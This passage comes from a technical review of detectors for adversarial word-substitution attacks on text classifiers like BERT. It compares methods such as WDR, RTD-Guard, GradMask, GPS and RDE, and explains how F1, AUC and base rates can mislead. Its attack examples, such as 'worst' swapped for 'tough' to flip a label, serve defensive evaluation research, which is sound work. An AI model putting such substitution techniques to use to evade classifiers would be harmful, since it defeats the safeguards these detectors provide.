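Here y is the label that the victim model predicts for the full text, x∖xᵢ is the text with the word xᵢ replaced by an "unknown word" marker, and f gives the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. WDR is therefore the logit of y minus the highest logit of any other label, both computed after the word is replaced. A negative value means that the replacement changed the predicted label.

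In one of the paper's examples, an attack changed "the worst trash I have ever seen" to "the tough trash" and a "sick joke" to a "silly joke", which flipped the victim model's label from negative to positive. The table gives the predicted label's lead in each version.

| Word removed | Original review, predicted negative | Attacked review, predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
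| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing "tough" reverses the attacked review's label, while the original stays negative even without "worst". Words the attack didn't change also matter more in the attacked review, which loses 3.23 points when "absolutely" is removed, compared with 0.03 for the original.

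The detector sorts the scores of all words by size, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a classifier made of 29 small decision trees. Because the scores are sorted, the classifier receives no information about which word produced which score.

WDR needs only output probabilities from the victim model, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A WDR of −3.64, for example, means that the victim model now gives "negative" about 38 times the probability of "positive". The main drawback is the number of queries, which for a text of median length is about 45 on AG-News and about 162 on IMDB.

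#### GradMask and RTD-Guard

GradMask reduces the number of queries by masking only the words that matter most to the prediction. According to Zhu and colleagues, it finds these words with the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each word's vector changes slightly. It then replaces them with the blank marker used in BERT's training and measures the change in confidence.

Masking an important word can also lower the classifier's confidence in an authentic text. In a negative review, for example, the gradient may point to "terrible". Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask raised many more false alarms when it masked more words, so they set it to mask only one, or two for TextFooler-adjusted, where two gave the best results. Choosing the number based on results for a particular attack is a form of tuning on attacked texts.

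RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, masks words that look out of place instead of words that matter to the prediction. To find them, it uses ELECTRA, a language model whose training closely resembles the detection task. During that training, a smaller model replaced about 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learned to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA without further training:

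1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the victim model with the original text x and the masked text xᵐ.
4. It computes the score S = (f(x)ᵧ − f(xᵐ)ᵧ)², where y is the label of the unmasked text, and flags the text if S exceeds 0.09. This corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one of the paper's examples, BERT correctly labelled a news item about an e-mail scam as science and technology. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then labelled the item as world news with a confidence of 0.54. ELECTRA selected "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unchanged "chief" elsewhere in the text. With these masked, BERT gave science and technology a confidence of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. The shift was therefore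 at least 0.50, and the score at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

ELECTRA also flags irrelevant tokens. In another item, two of the five masks covered the "#" and ";" of "#39;", a leftover HTML code for an apostrophe. Such mistakes do little harm as long as the remaining masks cover the swapped words. In authentic texts, ELECTRA tends to flag names, rare terms and connecting words, which usually carry less of the meaning than words selected by gradient. RTD-Guard can therefore mask several words without raising many false alarms.

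Which words are altered matters much more than how they are altered. Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the suspicious tokens, replacing them with the "unknown word" marker, and filling the gaps with a language model's predictions, and the results hardly changed. Squaring the shift in confidence also makes little difference, because a threshold on the square flags the same texts as the corresponding threshold on the size of the shift. Squaring does remove the sign, so RTD-Guard also flags a text if masking raises the confidence by more than 0.3, while FGWS reacts only to a drop.

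RTD-Guard needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text it checks. Zhu and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

#### GPS

GPS measures changes in the victim model's internal vector instead of its confidence. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, average the vectors in the victim model's last layer to get a single vector e for the text. They rank the words by gradient, mask each of the top 20 separately, and compute

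sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ),

where eₖ is the vector of the text with word k masked. The score is 0 if the direction of the vector does not change. A small neural network then reads the sensitivities and gradient scores in the order of the words. It learns from attacked and authentic texts how to tell the two apart.

On average, masking a word moved the vector about twice as far in attacked texts (0.028) as in authentic ones (0.014). The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words instead (0.026 against 0.013). Attacked texts therefore seem to be less stable as a whole, which fits the effect of removing "absolutely" in the WDR example, although Tuck and Verma attribute the difference mainly to the words that the attack had changed. The choice of words still matters for detection, because accuracy was lower with random words in all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and victim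 model. The network probably uses the pattern of movement across words as well as the average.

#### Three related detectors

*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents UAPAD, which adds the same precomputed disturbance to the word vectors of every text and flags a text if its label changes. According to Zhu and colleagues, VoteTRANS replaces words with synonyms, queries the victim model with each version and takes a vote among the labels. According to Tuck and Verma, the sharpness detector by Zheng and colleagues searches for the small change to the input that most increases the victim model's loss (its training measure of error), and uses the size of that increase as its signal.

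### Requirements and running times

The table lists what each detector needs. "Runs" is the number of times the victim model must process a text or a modified version of it, including the run that produces the label if the detector uses the label.

| Detector | Attacked texts | White-box access | Runs per text | Other data or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | For tuning | No | 2 | Word counts from the training texts, synonyms |
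| Perplexity | None for the score | No | 0 | GPT-2 |
| MLE, RDE | None | Yes | 1 | Training texts |
| LID | For training | Yes | 1 | Authentic texts as neighbours |
| MDRE | For training | Not for the labels | 1 | Training texts, four language models |
| WDR | For training | No | Number of words + 1 | Authentic texts for training |
| GradMask | None for training | Yes | 2, plus a gradient | None |
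| RTD-Guard | None for training | No | 2 | ELECTRA |
| GPS | For training | Yes | 21, plus a gradient | Authentic texts for training |
| UAPAD | None | Yes | 2 | Unrelated sentences |
| VoteTRANS | None for training | No | Grows with words × synonyms | Synonyms |

Needing the model's training texts can also be a serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues point out that some companies hand over a trained model but keep the customer data they trained it on. The recipient could inspect the model's internals but, without that data, could not fit RDE as its designers intended. UAPAD avoids this problem by computing its disturbance from sentences in an unrelated dataset.

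Zhu and colleagues timed seven of these methods on the same 2,444 AG-News texts, using a single graphics card. The last column compares each time with the 8.9 seconds the victim model took on its own.

| Method | Total time | Multiple of the victim model's time |
|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 4.0 |
| MLE | 40.6 s | 4.6 |
| RDE | 63.9 s | 7.2 |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 8.8 |
| Perplexity | 123.1 s | 13.8 |
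| GradMask | 168.3 s | 18.9 |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 43.2 |

RTD-Guard takes four times as long as the victim model alone, though Zhu and colleagues call the increase marginal. Of the 35.3 seconds it took in total, the two queries account for 17.8 and ELECTRA for 17.5. These figures are for the largest version of ELECTRA, which has 335 million parameters. With the smallest, which has 14 million, the total was 28.8 seconds, and detection was somewhat worse in most tests. Even the slower version takes only about 14 milliseconds per text.

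WDR tests each word of a text, so its running time grows with the number of words. On AG-News, where the median text has 44 words, it took 43 times as long as the victim model. The ratio would be considerably higher on IMDB reviews, which are longer.

The times for GradMask and perplexity are harder to explain. GradMask needs two runs and a gradient, which should take far less than 19 times as long as one run. Perplexity needs only one pass through GPT-2, yet took more than three times as long as RTD-Guard. Differences in the code, such as whether a program processes texts one at a time or in batches, may account for much of this.

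Gao and colleagues found the opposite order for FGWS and RDE. On 1,500 SST-2 sentences, FGWS took 4.2 seconds and RDE took 76.8. They measured time on the graphics processor, which would leave out any dictionary lookups that FGWS ran on the main processor. They may also have included the time to fit RDE. Running times from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even within one paper they depend partly on the quality of the code.

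A ranking by detection score alone includes methods that many users could not use. A company that rents a classifier through an online interface cannot use RDE, because it has no access to the classifier's internal vectors. It could use RTD-Guard, or WDR if one query per word is practical. A company that runs its own classifier could use RDE, and may prefer it to a black-box detector with a slightly higher score because RDE needs no second language model.

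Access to attacked texts affects the scores more directly. A detector that is trained on PWWS texts and tested on other PWWS texts has seen examples of what it must find, while RDE has seen none. If the trained detector scores higher, the advantage may come from its design or from those examples, and we cannot tell which from the ranking. The opposite result is easier to interpret, because the examples cannot explain a lead for the detector that lacked them. Yoo and colleagues gave FGWS attacked texts for tuning and RDE none, and RDE still had the higher AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model.

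## What precision, recall, accuracy, F1 and AUC say on a balanced set

Yoo and colleagues found that FGWS had higher recall and F1 than RDE in four of the 29 combinations where RDE had the higher AUC. Both rankings come from the same scores on the same texts, so the choice of metric can decide which detector looks better. On a balanced set, precision, accuracy and F1 can all be calculated from recall and the false positive rate, so a reader can use those two rates to check a published table.

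### Three scores from two rates

Let t be the recall and f the false positive rate. In a set with m attacked and m authentic texts, the detector flags t·m of the attacked texts and f·m of the authentic ones. Putting these numbers into the definitions makes m cancel out:

- Precision = t / (t + f)
- Accuracy = (1 + t − f) / 2
- F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). On a balanced set, this is 2t / (2t + f + 1 − t), where t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. The formula does not include true negatives.

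RDE had a recall of 96.6% at a false positive rate of 10% on IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, with BERT as the victim model. Given 1,000 attacked and 1,000 authentic texts, it would flag 966 of the attacked texts and 100 of the authentic ones. Precision is then 966/1,066, or 90.6%, and accuracy is (966 + 900)/2,000, or 93.3%. F1 is 1,932/2,066, or 93.5%, which is the F1 that Yoo and colleagues report.

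They fixed the false positive rate f at 10% for all detectors, so F1 depends only on recall t and equals 2t / (1.1 + t). Their F1 column gives no information beyond their recall column, and it makes differences between good detectors look smaller. When the attack was PWWS instead of TextFooler, RDE's recall on IMDB fell from 96.6% to 87.8%, so it missed 3.6 times as many attacked reviews, but F1 fell only from 93.5% to 88.8%.

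### The detector that flags everything

A program that flags every text has t = f = 1. On a balanced set, its precision and accuracy are both 50%, as with any guessing, but its F1 is 2/3. The table compares it with a program that flags a random tenth of the texts and with two of RDE's results against BERT.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
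| Flags every text | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Flags a random tenth | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| RDE, SST-2, BAE | 48.0% | 10% | 82.8% | 69.0% | 60.7% |
| RDE, IMDB, TextFooler | 96.6% | 10% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 93.5% |

On SST-2 sentences attacked with BAE, RDE classifies 69% of the texts correctly, and a program that flags every text classifies only half correctly, yet RDE has the lower F1. On a balanced set, any detector with a false positive rate of 10% and a recall below 55% has a lower F1 than that program. This is true of three of RDE's six results on SST-2.

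F1 can rise while accuracy falls because it does not count the authentic texts that a detector correctly lets through. Suppose lowering the threshold raises recall by Δt and the false positive rate by Δf. Accuracy improves only if Δt is larger than Δf, but F1 improves as long as Δt/Δf is larger than t/(1 + f), which is less than 1 for any imperfect detector. For RDE in the SST-2 example, t/(1 + f) is 0.44. If a lower threshold raised its recall by 20 points and its false positive rate by 40, F1 would rise from 60.8% to 62.4%, while accuracy would fall from 69% to 59%. A threshold tuned for F1 can therefore produce many more false alarms than one tuned for accuracy, especially when the detector is weak.

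### Working out an unreported false positive rate

The F1 formula can be solved for the false positive rate:

f = 2t / F1 − 1 − t.

This helps with papers that report only F1 and recall. Mosca and colleagues gave these two figures in their main comparison of their detector, WDR, with FGWS on balanced test sets. They trained the version of WDR in the next table on IMDB reviews attacked with PWWS. Rotten Tomatoes is a set of short film reviews. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas, assuming that F1 refers to the attacked class, and are approximate because the published figures for WDR are averages with a spread.

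| Test set | Detector | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | WDR | 94.2% | 92.1% | 10% | 92% |
| IMDB, PWWS | FGWS | 82.7% | 89.5% | 2% | 90% |
| Yelp, PWWS | WDR | 85.3% | 89.4% | 6% | 90% |
| Yelp, PWWS | FGWS | 85.6% | 91.2% | 2% | 92% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | WDR | 82.2% | 68.5% | 58% | 62% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | FGWS | 18.5% | 29.4% | 7% | 56% |

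On IMDB, WDR caught 11.5 percentage points more of the attacked reviews than FGWS but raised about five times as many false alarms, so part of its lead in recall may come from a looser threshold. On Yelp, the two had almost the same recall, but FGWS raised fewer false alarms, so it was the better detector at these thresholds.

The Rotten Tomatoes result is the most misleading. Neither detector was of much use there, although WDR's F1 of 68.5% makes it look decisively better than FGWS, at 29.4%. Flagging every review would give an F1 of 66.7%. WDR flagged more than half of the authentic reviews, and its accuracy was only about 6 points above that of FGWS.

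### An upper limit on F1

If the false positive rate f is 10%, even a detector that catches every attacked text has an F1 of 2/2.1, or 95.2%, on a balanced set. A higher F1 means that the false positive rate was below 10% or that attacked texts were in the majority.

Zhu and colleagues report F1 alongside recall at a false positive rate of 10%. Five of RTD-Guard's twelve F1 scores are above 95.2%, the highest possible at that rate on a balanced set. The top score, 97.1% on Yelp reviews attacked with TextFooler-adjusted, would require a false positive rate of 6% or less on such a set. The F1 scores must therefore come from a different threshold than the recall figures, or from a set with more attacked than authentic texts. A different threshold seems likely, because RTD-Guard's default threshold does not correspond to any particular false positive rate. Combining the two columns to work out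 precision would give a wrong answer.

Yoo and colleagues also report four F1 scores above the limit, between 95.4% and 95.9%, all for RDE against TextFooler-adjusted. They describe their class ratio as only roughly even, and a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4 attacked texts per authentic one would be enough to explain the excess.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacked texts that the detector flags, t, and the share of authentic texts that it does not flag, 1 − f. This gives (t + 1 − f)/2. Unlike precision and F1, it does not change with the class ratio. On a balanced set it equals ordinary accuracy.

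*Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that learns from the victim model's attention patterns and from word frequencies. It averaged an F1 of 89.69% and a balanced accuracy of 89.70%. On a balanced set, these two scores are equal when the share of authentic texts the detector wrongly flags equals the share of attacked texts it misses.

For comparison, they also ran RDE, but on a different mix of texts. They fitted it to 80% of the authentic texts and tested it on the remaining 20% and all the attacked ones. If each class started with 1,000 texts, as it did for their own detector, the test had five attacked texts for every authentic one. Flagging every text in such a set gives an F1 of 90.9%. RDE's F1 is therefore probably inflated, but its balanced accuracy can still be compared with the other detectors'.

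Sabir and colleagues selected their detector by a further score, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is the correlation between the detector's decisions and the true classes, from −1 to 1, and on a balanced set it comes to

(t − f) / √((t + f)(2 − t − f)).

This coefficient is 0 for guessing. RDE would score 0.87 in the IMDB example and 0.42 in the SST-2 example. Unlike F1, the coefficient places RDE well above guessing on SST-2.

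### Choosing the threshold

All of these scores depend on the threshold, and papers choose it in different ways.

One way to set the threshold is to fix the false positive rate. The researcher chooses the threshold so that a given share of the authentic texts, such as 10%, scores above it. This requires no attacked texts, so a company could do the same with its own data. It also allows a fair comparison of recall, because all detectors raise equally many false alarms. Yoo and colleagues say the right rate depends on how critical safety is in the application, and they hope researchers will adopt a stricter standard than 10% as detectors improve.

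Researchers can also choose the threshold on a validation set separate from the test set, as Zhu and colleagues did for RTD-Guard. The validation set needs only authentic texts if the goal is a certain false positive rate. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 requires attacked texts too, and the threshold then depends on which attack produced them and how many there are.

Some detector settings, such as FGWS's frequency threshold and the number of words GradMask masks, vary between attacks, so a row of results across four attacks may come from several versions of one detector. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect has to pick one version, and its results on the other attacks may be worse than those in the table.

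*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest error that any fixed threshold achieves. This is a best case, because finding that threshold requires knowing which texts are adversarial. The paper's detector, LAROUSSE, measures how central a text's vector is among the vectors of training texts in its predicted class. With BERT as the victim model, its lowest error averaged 19.5%, or an accuracy of 80.5%.

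A few detectors have no adjustable score. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) presents one called RS&V. It makes 25 copies of the text and replaces many of the words in each with random synonyms (up to 60% in news items, 80% in IMDB reviews). It then adds up the victim model's logits for the copies and flags the text if the resulting label differs from the model's label for the original. The output is a yes or a no, so each configuration has one recall and one false positive rate. A fair comparison with a detector that has a threshold would require setting that threshold to give the same false positive rate.

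### AUC and related scores

AUC does not require choosing a threshold, because it compares the scores of attacked and authentic texts in pairs. Suppose three attacked texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three authentic ones score 6, 3 and 1. The attacked text has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair 4 and 6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%.

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area includes thresholds at which a detector flags half or more of the authentic texts, which few operators would accept.

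The next table shows what an AUC might mean in practice. It assumes that the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, which is only approximately true of real scores.

| AUC | Recall at a false positive rate of 10% | False positive rate at a recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 95% | 85% | 15% |
| 98% | 95% | 5% |

Under this model, a detector with an AUC of 90% would still miss three in ten attacked texts at a false positive rate of 10%. RDE had an AUC of 81.0% on SST-2 with BAE, for which the model gives a recall of 48%, which matches the reported recall.

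Other detectors deviate considerably from the model. On SST-2 sentences attacked with PWWS, with BERT as the victim model, RDE and FGWS had almost the same AUC, 86.6% and 86.7%, but at a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacked sentences and RDE only 54.3%.

The shape of the curves explains the difference. If a detector gives only yes-or-no answers, its curve is two straight lines meeting at the point (f, t), and the area under them is (1 + t − f)/2, the same as accuracy. For FGWS this comes to 85.0%, close to its full AUC, so it behaves much like a yes-or-no test. This makes sense because FGWS gives a score of zero to every text in which it finds no word to replace. For RDE the same formula gives 72.2%. The rest of its AUC comes from the shape of its curve, including thresholds with more than 10% false alarms. An operator whose limit is 10% false alarms would do better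 with FGWS here.

#### False positive rate at 90% recall

Colombo and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 90% of the attacked texts. They attribute this choice to Yoo and colleagues, who instead fixed the false positive rate at 10% and reported recall. The two figures are easy to confuse because both involve a 10 and a 90, but a lower value is better for the first and a higher value for the second. They describe roughly the same point on the curve only if it passes through or near 10% false positives and 90% recall.

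The false positive rate at 90% recall can differ a lot between detectors with similar AUCs. The table shows Colombo and colleagues' results for four of their detectors with BERT as the victim model, averaged over three datasets, nine attacks and ten random draws of texts. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the class centre that MLE and RDE also rely on. "Last layer" and "logits" indicate which of the victim model's outputs the detector used.

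| Detector | AUC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 88.8% | 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, logits | 90.1% | 32.3% |
| LAROUSSE, logits | 91.9% | 35.8% |
| LAROUSSE, last layer | 92.0% | 32.1% |

From the first row to the second, AUC rises by 1.3 points and the false positive rate falls by 17.4 points. From the second to the third, AUC rises by another 1.8 points, but the false positive rate also rises. Ranking by AUC would therefore put the third detector ahead of the second, although the second raises fewer false alarms at this level of recall.

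#### Area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall. On a balanced set, precision is t/(t + f), so the curve contains the same information as the ROC curve, and guessing gives an area of about 50% under either curve. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to thresholds with few false alarms, because precision drops quickly as f rises from zero.

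Unlike AUC, this area also depends on which class counts as positive. Colombo and colleagues report a value for each choice, 90.9% and 84.5% for the Mahalanobis distance on BERT's last layer. If a paper gives only one figure and doesn't name the positive class, that figure is hard to compare with those in other papers.

### "Detection accuracy" that does not measure detection

Papers use metric names inconsistently. Yoo and colleagues' misworded definition of the true positive rate is a minor case, but Wang and colleagues' use of "detection accuracy" has larger consequences. They define it as the share of texts that have the correct label after the detector has tried to repair them. When RS&V flags a text, it outputs the combined label of the 25 copies. The score therefore measures the victim model, detector and repair together, and it can be computed even for a victim model with no detector.

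The difference is clearest on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics. Against TextFooler, with a simple neural network as the victim model, RS&V had a "detection accuracy" of 61.6% and an F1 of 93.2%. These figures can't both measure detection on a balanced set, because an F1 of 93.2% requires an accuracy of at least 92.7%. The victim model labels only 69.5% of the authentic texts correctly, so even catching every attack and restoring the original prediction would not raise "detection accuracy" much above that level. On AG-News, where the same type of model is right 92.1% of the time, RS&V had a "detection accuracy" of 86.0% and an F1 of 94.8%. The F1 scores are close, and most of the 24-point gap in "detection accuracy" arises because the Yahoo! Answers topics are harder to classify.

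The results for undefended models also show that these test sets contain failed attacks. Without a detector, BERT's "detection accuracy" on AG-News was 61.3% against TextFooler, which means it still classified most of the attacked texts correctly. This figure is not comparable with the 50% accuracy a detector would get by guessing on a balanced set.

### Sampling error

If a detector catches 90% of 250 independent attacked texts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 86.3% to 93.7%.

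The same margin applies to a false positive rate of 10% measured on 250 authentic texts. If the researcher fixed the threshold in advance, the margin is about 2.6 points for accuracy and F1 and about 3.4 points for precision. Very low false positive rates are even harder to establish. A detector that raises no false alarms on 250 authentic texts could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.2%.

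The margin of error for the difference between two detectors' recalls depends on whether they were tested on the same texts. With recalls near 90% on separate sets of 250 attacked texts each, the margin is about 5.3 points. On a shared set, it depends on how often the detectors disagree. Suppose one catches 225 of the 250 texts and the other catches 230. If the second catches every text the first does and five more, two equally good detectors would show a gap this lopsided by chance about 6 times in 100. If instead the first catches 10 texts that the second misses, and the second catches 15 that the first misses, a gap of five or more would arise by chance about 4 times in 10. The recalls are the same in both cases, so researchers would need to publish the individual decisions to distinguish them.

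The plus-or-minus figures in results tables often cover only part of the uncertainty in a result. Yoo and colleagues repeated each experiment three times with different random samples and report the standard error of the mean, which is 0.2 points for RDE's recall of 96.6%. With three repetitions, a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on each side, so the margin is 0.9 points. That margin still leaves out the uncertainty from using a single collection of attacked texts, because all three samples come from the same published one.

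Colombo and colleagues found much larger swings. On IMDB, the false positive rate at 90% recall varied by more than 30 points between random draws for two of the nine attacks. This metric is especially unstable because the tenth of attacked texts with the least suspicious scores determines the threshold. If many authentic texts have similar scores, a slight shift in the threshold changes the decision on all of them.

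## What happens to precision when attacked texts are rare

With BERT as the victim model, RDE catches 96.6% of the IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler at a false positive rate of 10%. On a balanced set, its precision is 90.6%. If only one incoming review in a hundred is attacked, its precision at the same threshold falls to 8.9%.

### Precision as a function of prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, the share of attacked texts among all texts the detector sees. A detector with recall t and false positive rate f correctly flags a share pt of all texts and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f. Its precision is therefore:

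precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 100,000 reviews, with RDE's recall of 96.6% and false positive rate of 10%.

| Prevalence | Attacked reviews caught | Authentic reviews flagged | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,300 of 50,000 | 5,000 | 90.6% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 9,660 of 10,000 | 9,000 | 51.8% | 90.7% | 67.4% |
| 1% | 966 of 1,000 | 9,900 | 8.9% | 90.1% | 16.3% |
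| 0.1% | 97 of 100 | 9,990 | 1.0% | 90.0% | 1.9% |

At a prevalence of 1%, about one in eleven flagged reviews has been attacked. Reading all the flagged reviews at a minute each takes 181 hours.

Accuracy stays near 90% throughout, so it does not reflect the drop in precision. That is also a poor score when only 1% of texts are attacked, because a program that never flags anything is then right 99% of the time. RDE is more accurate than that program only if its correct flags outnumber its false alarms, which at these rates requires a prevalence above f/(t + f), or 9.4%.

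The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × t / f

For RDE, t/f is 9.66, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 1 to 10. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.9% to 9.2%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16.3%. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves precision much more than raising recall does.

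RDE would need a false positive rate of about 0.11% to reach a precision of 90% at a prevalence of 1%, which means 107 false alarms instead of 9,900. This assumes that recall stays at 96.6%, but a stricter threshold also lowers recall. The bell-curve model from the discussion of AUC gives a rough estimate of how much. With RDE's AUC of 97.7%, a false positive rate of 1% would mean a recall of about 69% and a precision of 41%, and a precision of 90% would mean a recall of only about 27%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at such extreme thresholds, so the actual recall would still have to be measured.

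A detector with low precision can still be useful. At a prevalence of 1%, only 34 (0.04%) of the 89,134 reviews that RDE lets through are attacked. If a slower, more robust classifier handles the flagged reviews, it processes only 11% of the traffic. Discarding the flagged reviews does more harm, because the company loses a tenth of its authentic reviews. It may also misjudge its customers' opinions if those in the flagged reviews differ from the rest.

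### The base-rate argument

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test for it. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records come from an intrusion. Even if the software flags all of these records, only about two thirds of its alarms are real at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

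Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, because real figures were hard to get. He also had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on research in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. By that standard, most operators would already lose faith in RDE at a false positive rate of 10% and a prevalence of 10%, because nearly half of its flags would be false.

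Attackers can exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites old advice to try to get past an alarm system during working hours, when staff are more likely to be lax about an alarm because they are used to false ones. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a way to cause false alarms by changing texts so that detectors flag them while the classifier still labels them correctly.

In later work on intrusion detection, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

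A review site could also wait for several flags on the same account before acting. Suppose that 1% of accounts post only attacked reviews, the rest post only authentic ones, and RDE's errors on different reviews are independent. The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is then 8.9% after one flag, 49% after two in a row, and 90% after three. However, only 90% of attackers' accounts would be flagged on all of their first three reviews. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because an honest customer with an unusual style might trigger the detector every time.

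### How common attacked texts are

The 1% in these examples is an illustration. Yoo and colleagues call attacked texts sparse in the real world but give no figure, and neither Colombo and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report a measured prevalence for a deployed system. Prevalence probably also changes over time. A site might receive almost no attacked reviews for months and then many during a campaign against one product.

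The detector itself is a poor tool for measuring prevalence. If it flags a share φ of all texts, then φ = pt + (1 − p)f, which gives

p = (φ − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the operator assumes a false positive rate of 10%, but the true rate on the site's texts is 11%. The formula then gives a prevalence of 1.2% even if nobody is attacking the site. A small error in the false positive rate can therefore look like real attacks. Human checks of a random sample would help, but the judges in the test by Morris and colleagues often failed to recognise careful substitutions.

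### F1 in the unbalanced paired sets

Yoo and colleagues' paired sets contain few attacked texts if the attack rarely succeeds, so real results on them show the effect of prevalence. The table compares RDE's results on these sets and on the roughly balanced disjoint sets, with BERT as the victim model. Precision is calculated from recall and F1.

| Texts and attack | Design | Recall | AUC | F1 | Precision |
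|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler-adjusted | Disjoint | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 91% |
| IMDB, TextFooler-adjusted | Paired | 98.8% | 98.6% | 73.7% | 59% |
| AG-News, BAE | Disjoint | 96.6% | 96.9% | 93.7% | 91% |
| AG-News, BAE | Paired | 94.0% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 56% |
| AG-News, TextFooler-adjusted | Disjoint | 98.2% | 97.5% | 95.4% | 93% |
| AG-News, TextFooler-adjusted | Paired | 96.6% | 96.6% | 47.4% | 31% |

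On IMDB, recall did not change, but F1 fell by 21 points. With RoBERTa as the victim model, recall rose from 98.8% to 99.1%, while F1 fell from 95.9% to 62.1%.

The formula reproduces these results. On AG-News, TextFooler-adjusted succeeds on 5% of the correctly labelled texts, and BERT labels 94.2% of all texts correctly, so there should be about 21 authentic texts for each attacked one. RDE's recall and F1 imply the same ratio. On IMDB, its recall and F1 imply about seven authentic texts for each attacked one, although Yoo and colleagues describe the ratio as around one to nine, which would have given an F1 of about 68%.

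In the paired AG-News sets, RDE caught 96.0% of the texts from TextFooler and 96.6% of those from TextFooler-adjusted, but its F1 was 91.9% against TextFooler and only 47.4% against TextFooler-adjusted. F1 was lower because TextFooler-adjusted, the stricter attack, succeeds less often, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. A reader who compares only F1 scores could wrongly conclude that the stricter attack is much harder to detect.

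The baseline for F1 also changes with prevalence, p. A program that flags every text has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which falls from 67% on a balanced set to about 9% on the paired AG-News set with TextFooler-adjusted. RDE's F1 of 47.4% on that set is far better than flagging everything.

Attacked texts are much more common even in these sets than in the 1% example. With the TextFooler-adjusted attack, they make up about 13% of the IMDB set and 4.5% of the AG-News set. If only 1% of the IMDB texts were attacked, RDE's precision on that set would be about 9%.

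### The case for balanced sets

Researchers can still measure recall, the false positive rate and AUC on a balanced set. Recall depends only on the attacked texts, and the false positive rate only on the authentic ones. AUC compares attacked texts with authentic ones in pairs, so the class ratio doesn't affect it either. Readers can then use recall and the false positive rate to calculate precision for any prevalence.

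A test set with a realistic class ratio would also be inefficient. At a prevalence of 1%, a set of 2,000 texts contains only 20 attacked ones. If the detector's recall is 90%, the standard error of the recall estimate is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points in a balanced set of the same size. To include 1,000 attacked texts at that prevalence, a researcher would need 99,000 authentic ones, but the IMDB test set has only 25,000 reviews.

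A balanced test set is less helpful for measuring very low false positive rates. Suppose a detector flags one of 1,000 authentic texts. Its observed false positive rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. If recall is 96.6% and 1% of texts are attacked, precision could be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. If the detector instead flags 22 of 20,000 authentic texts, the range narrows to 85% to 93%. Authentic texts are easy to add because nobody has to attack them, so a better evaluation uses as many as possible and reports recall and the false positive rate separately.

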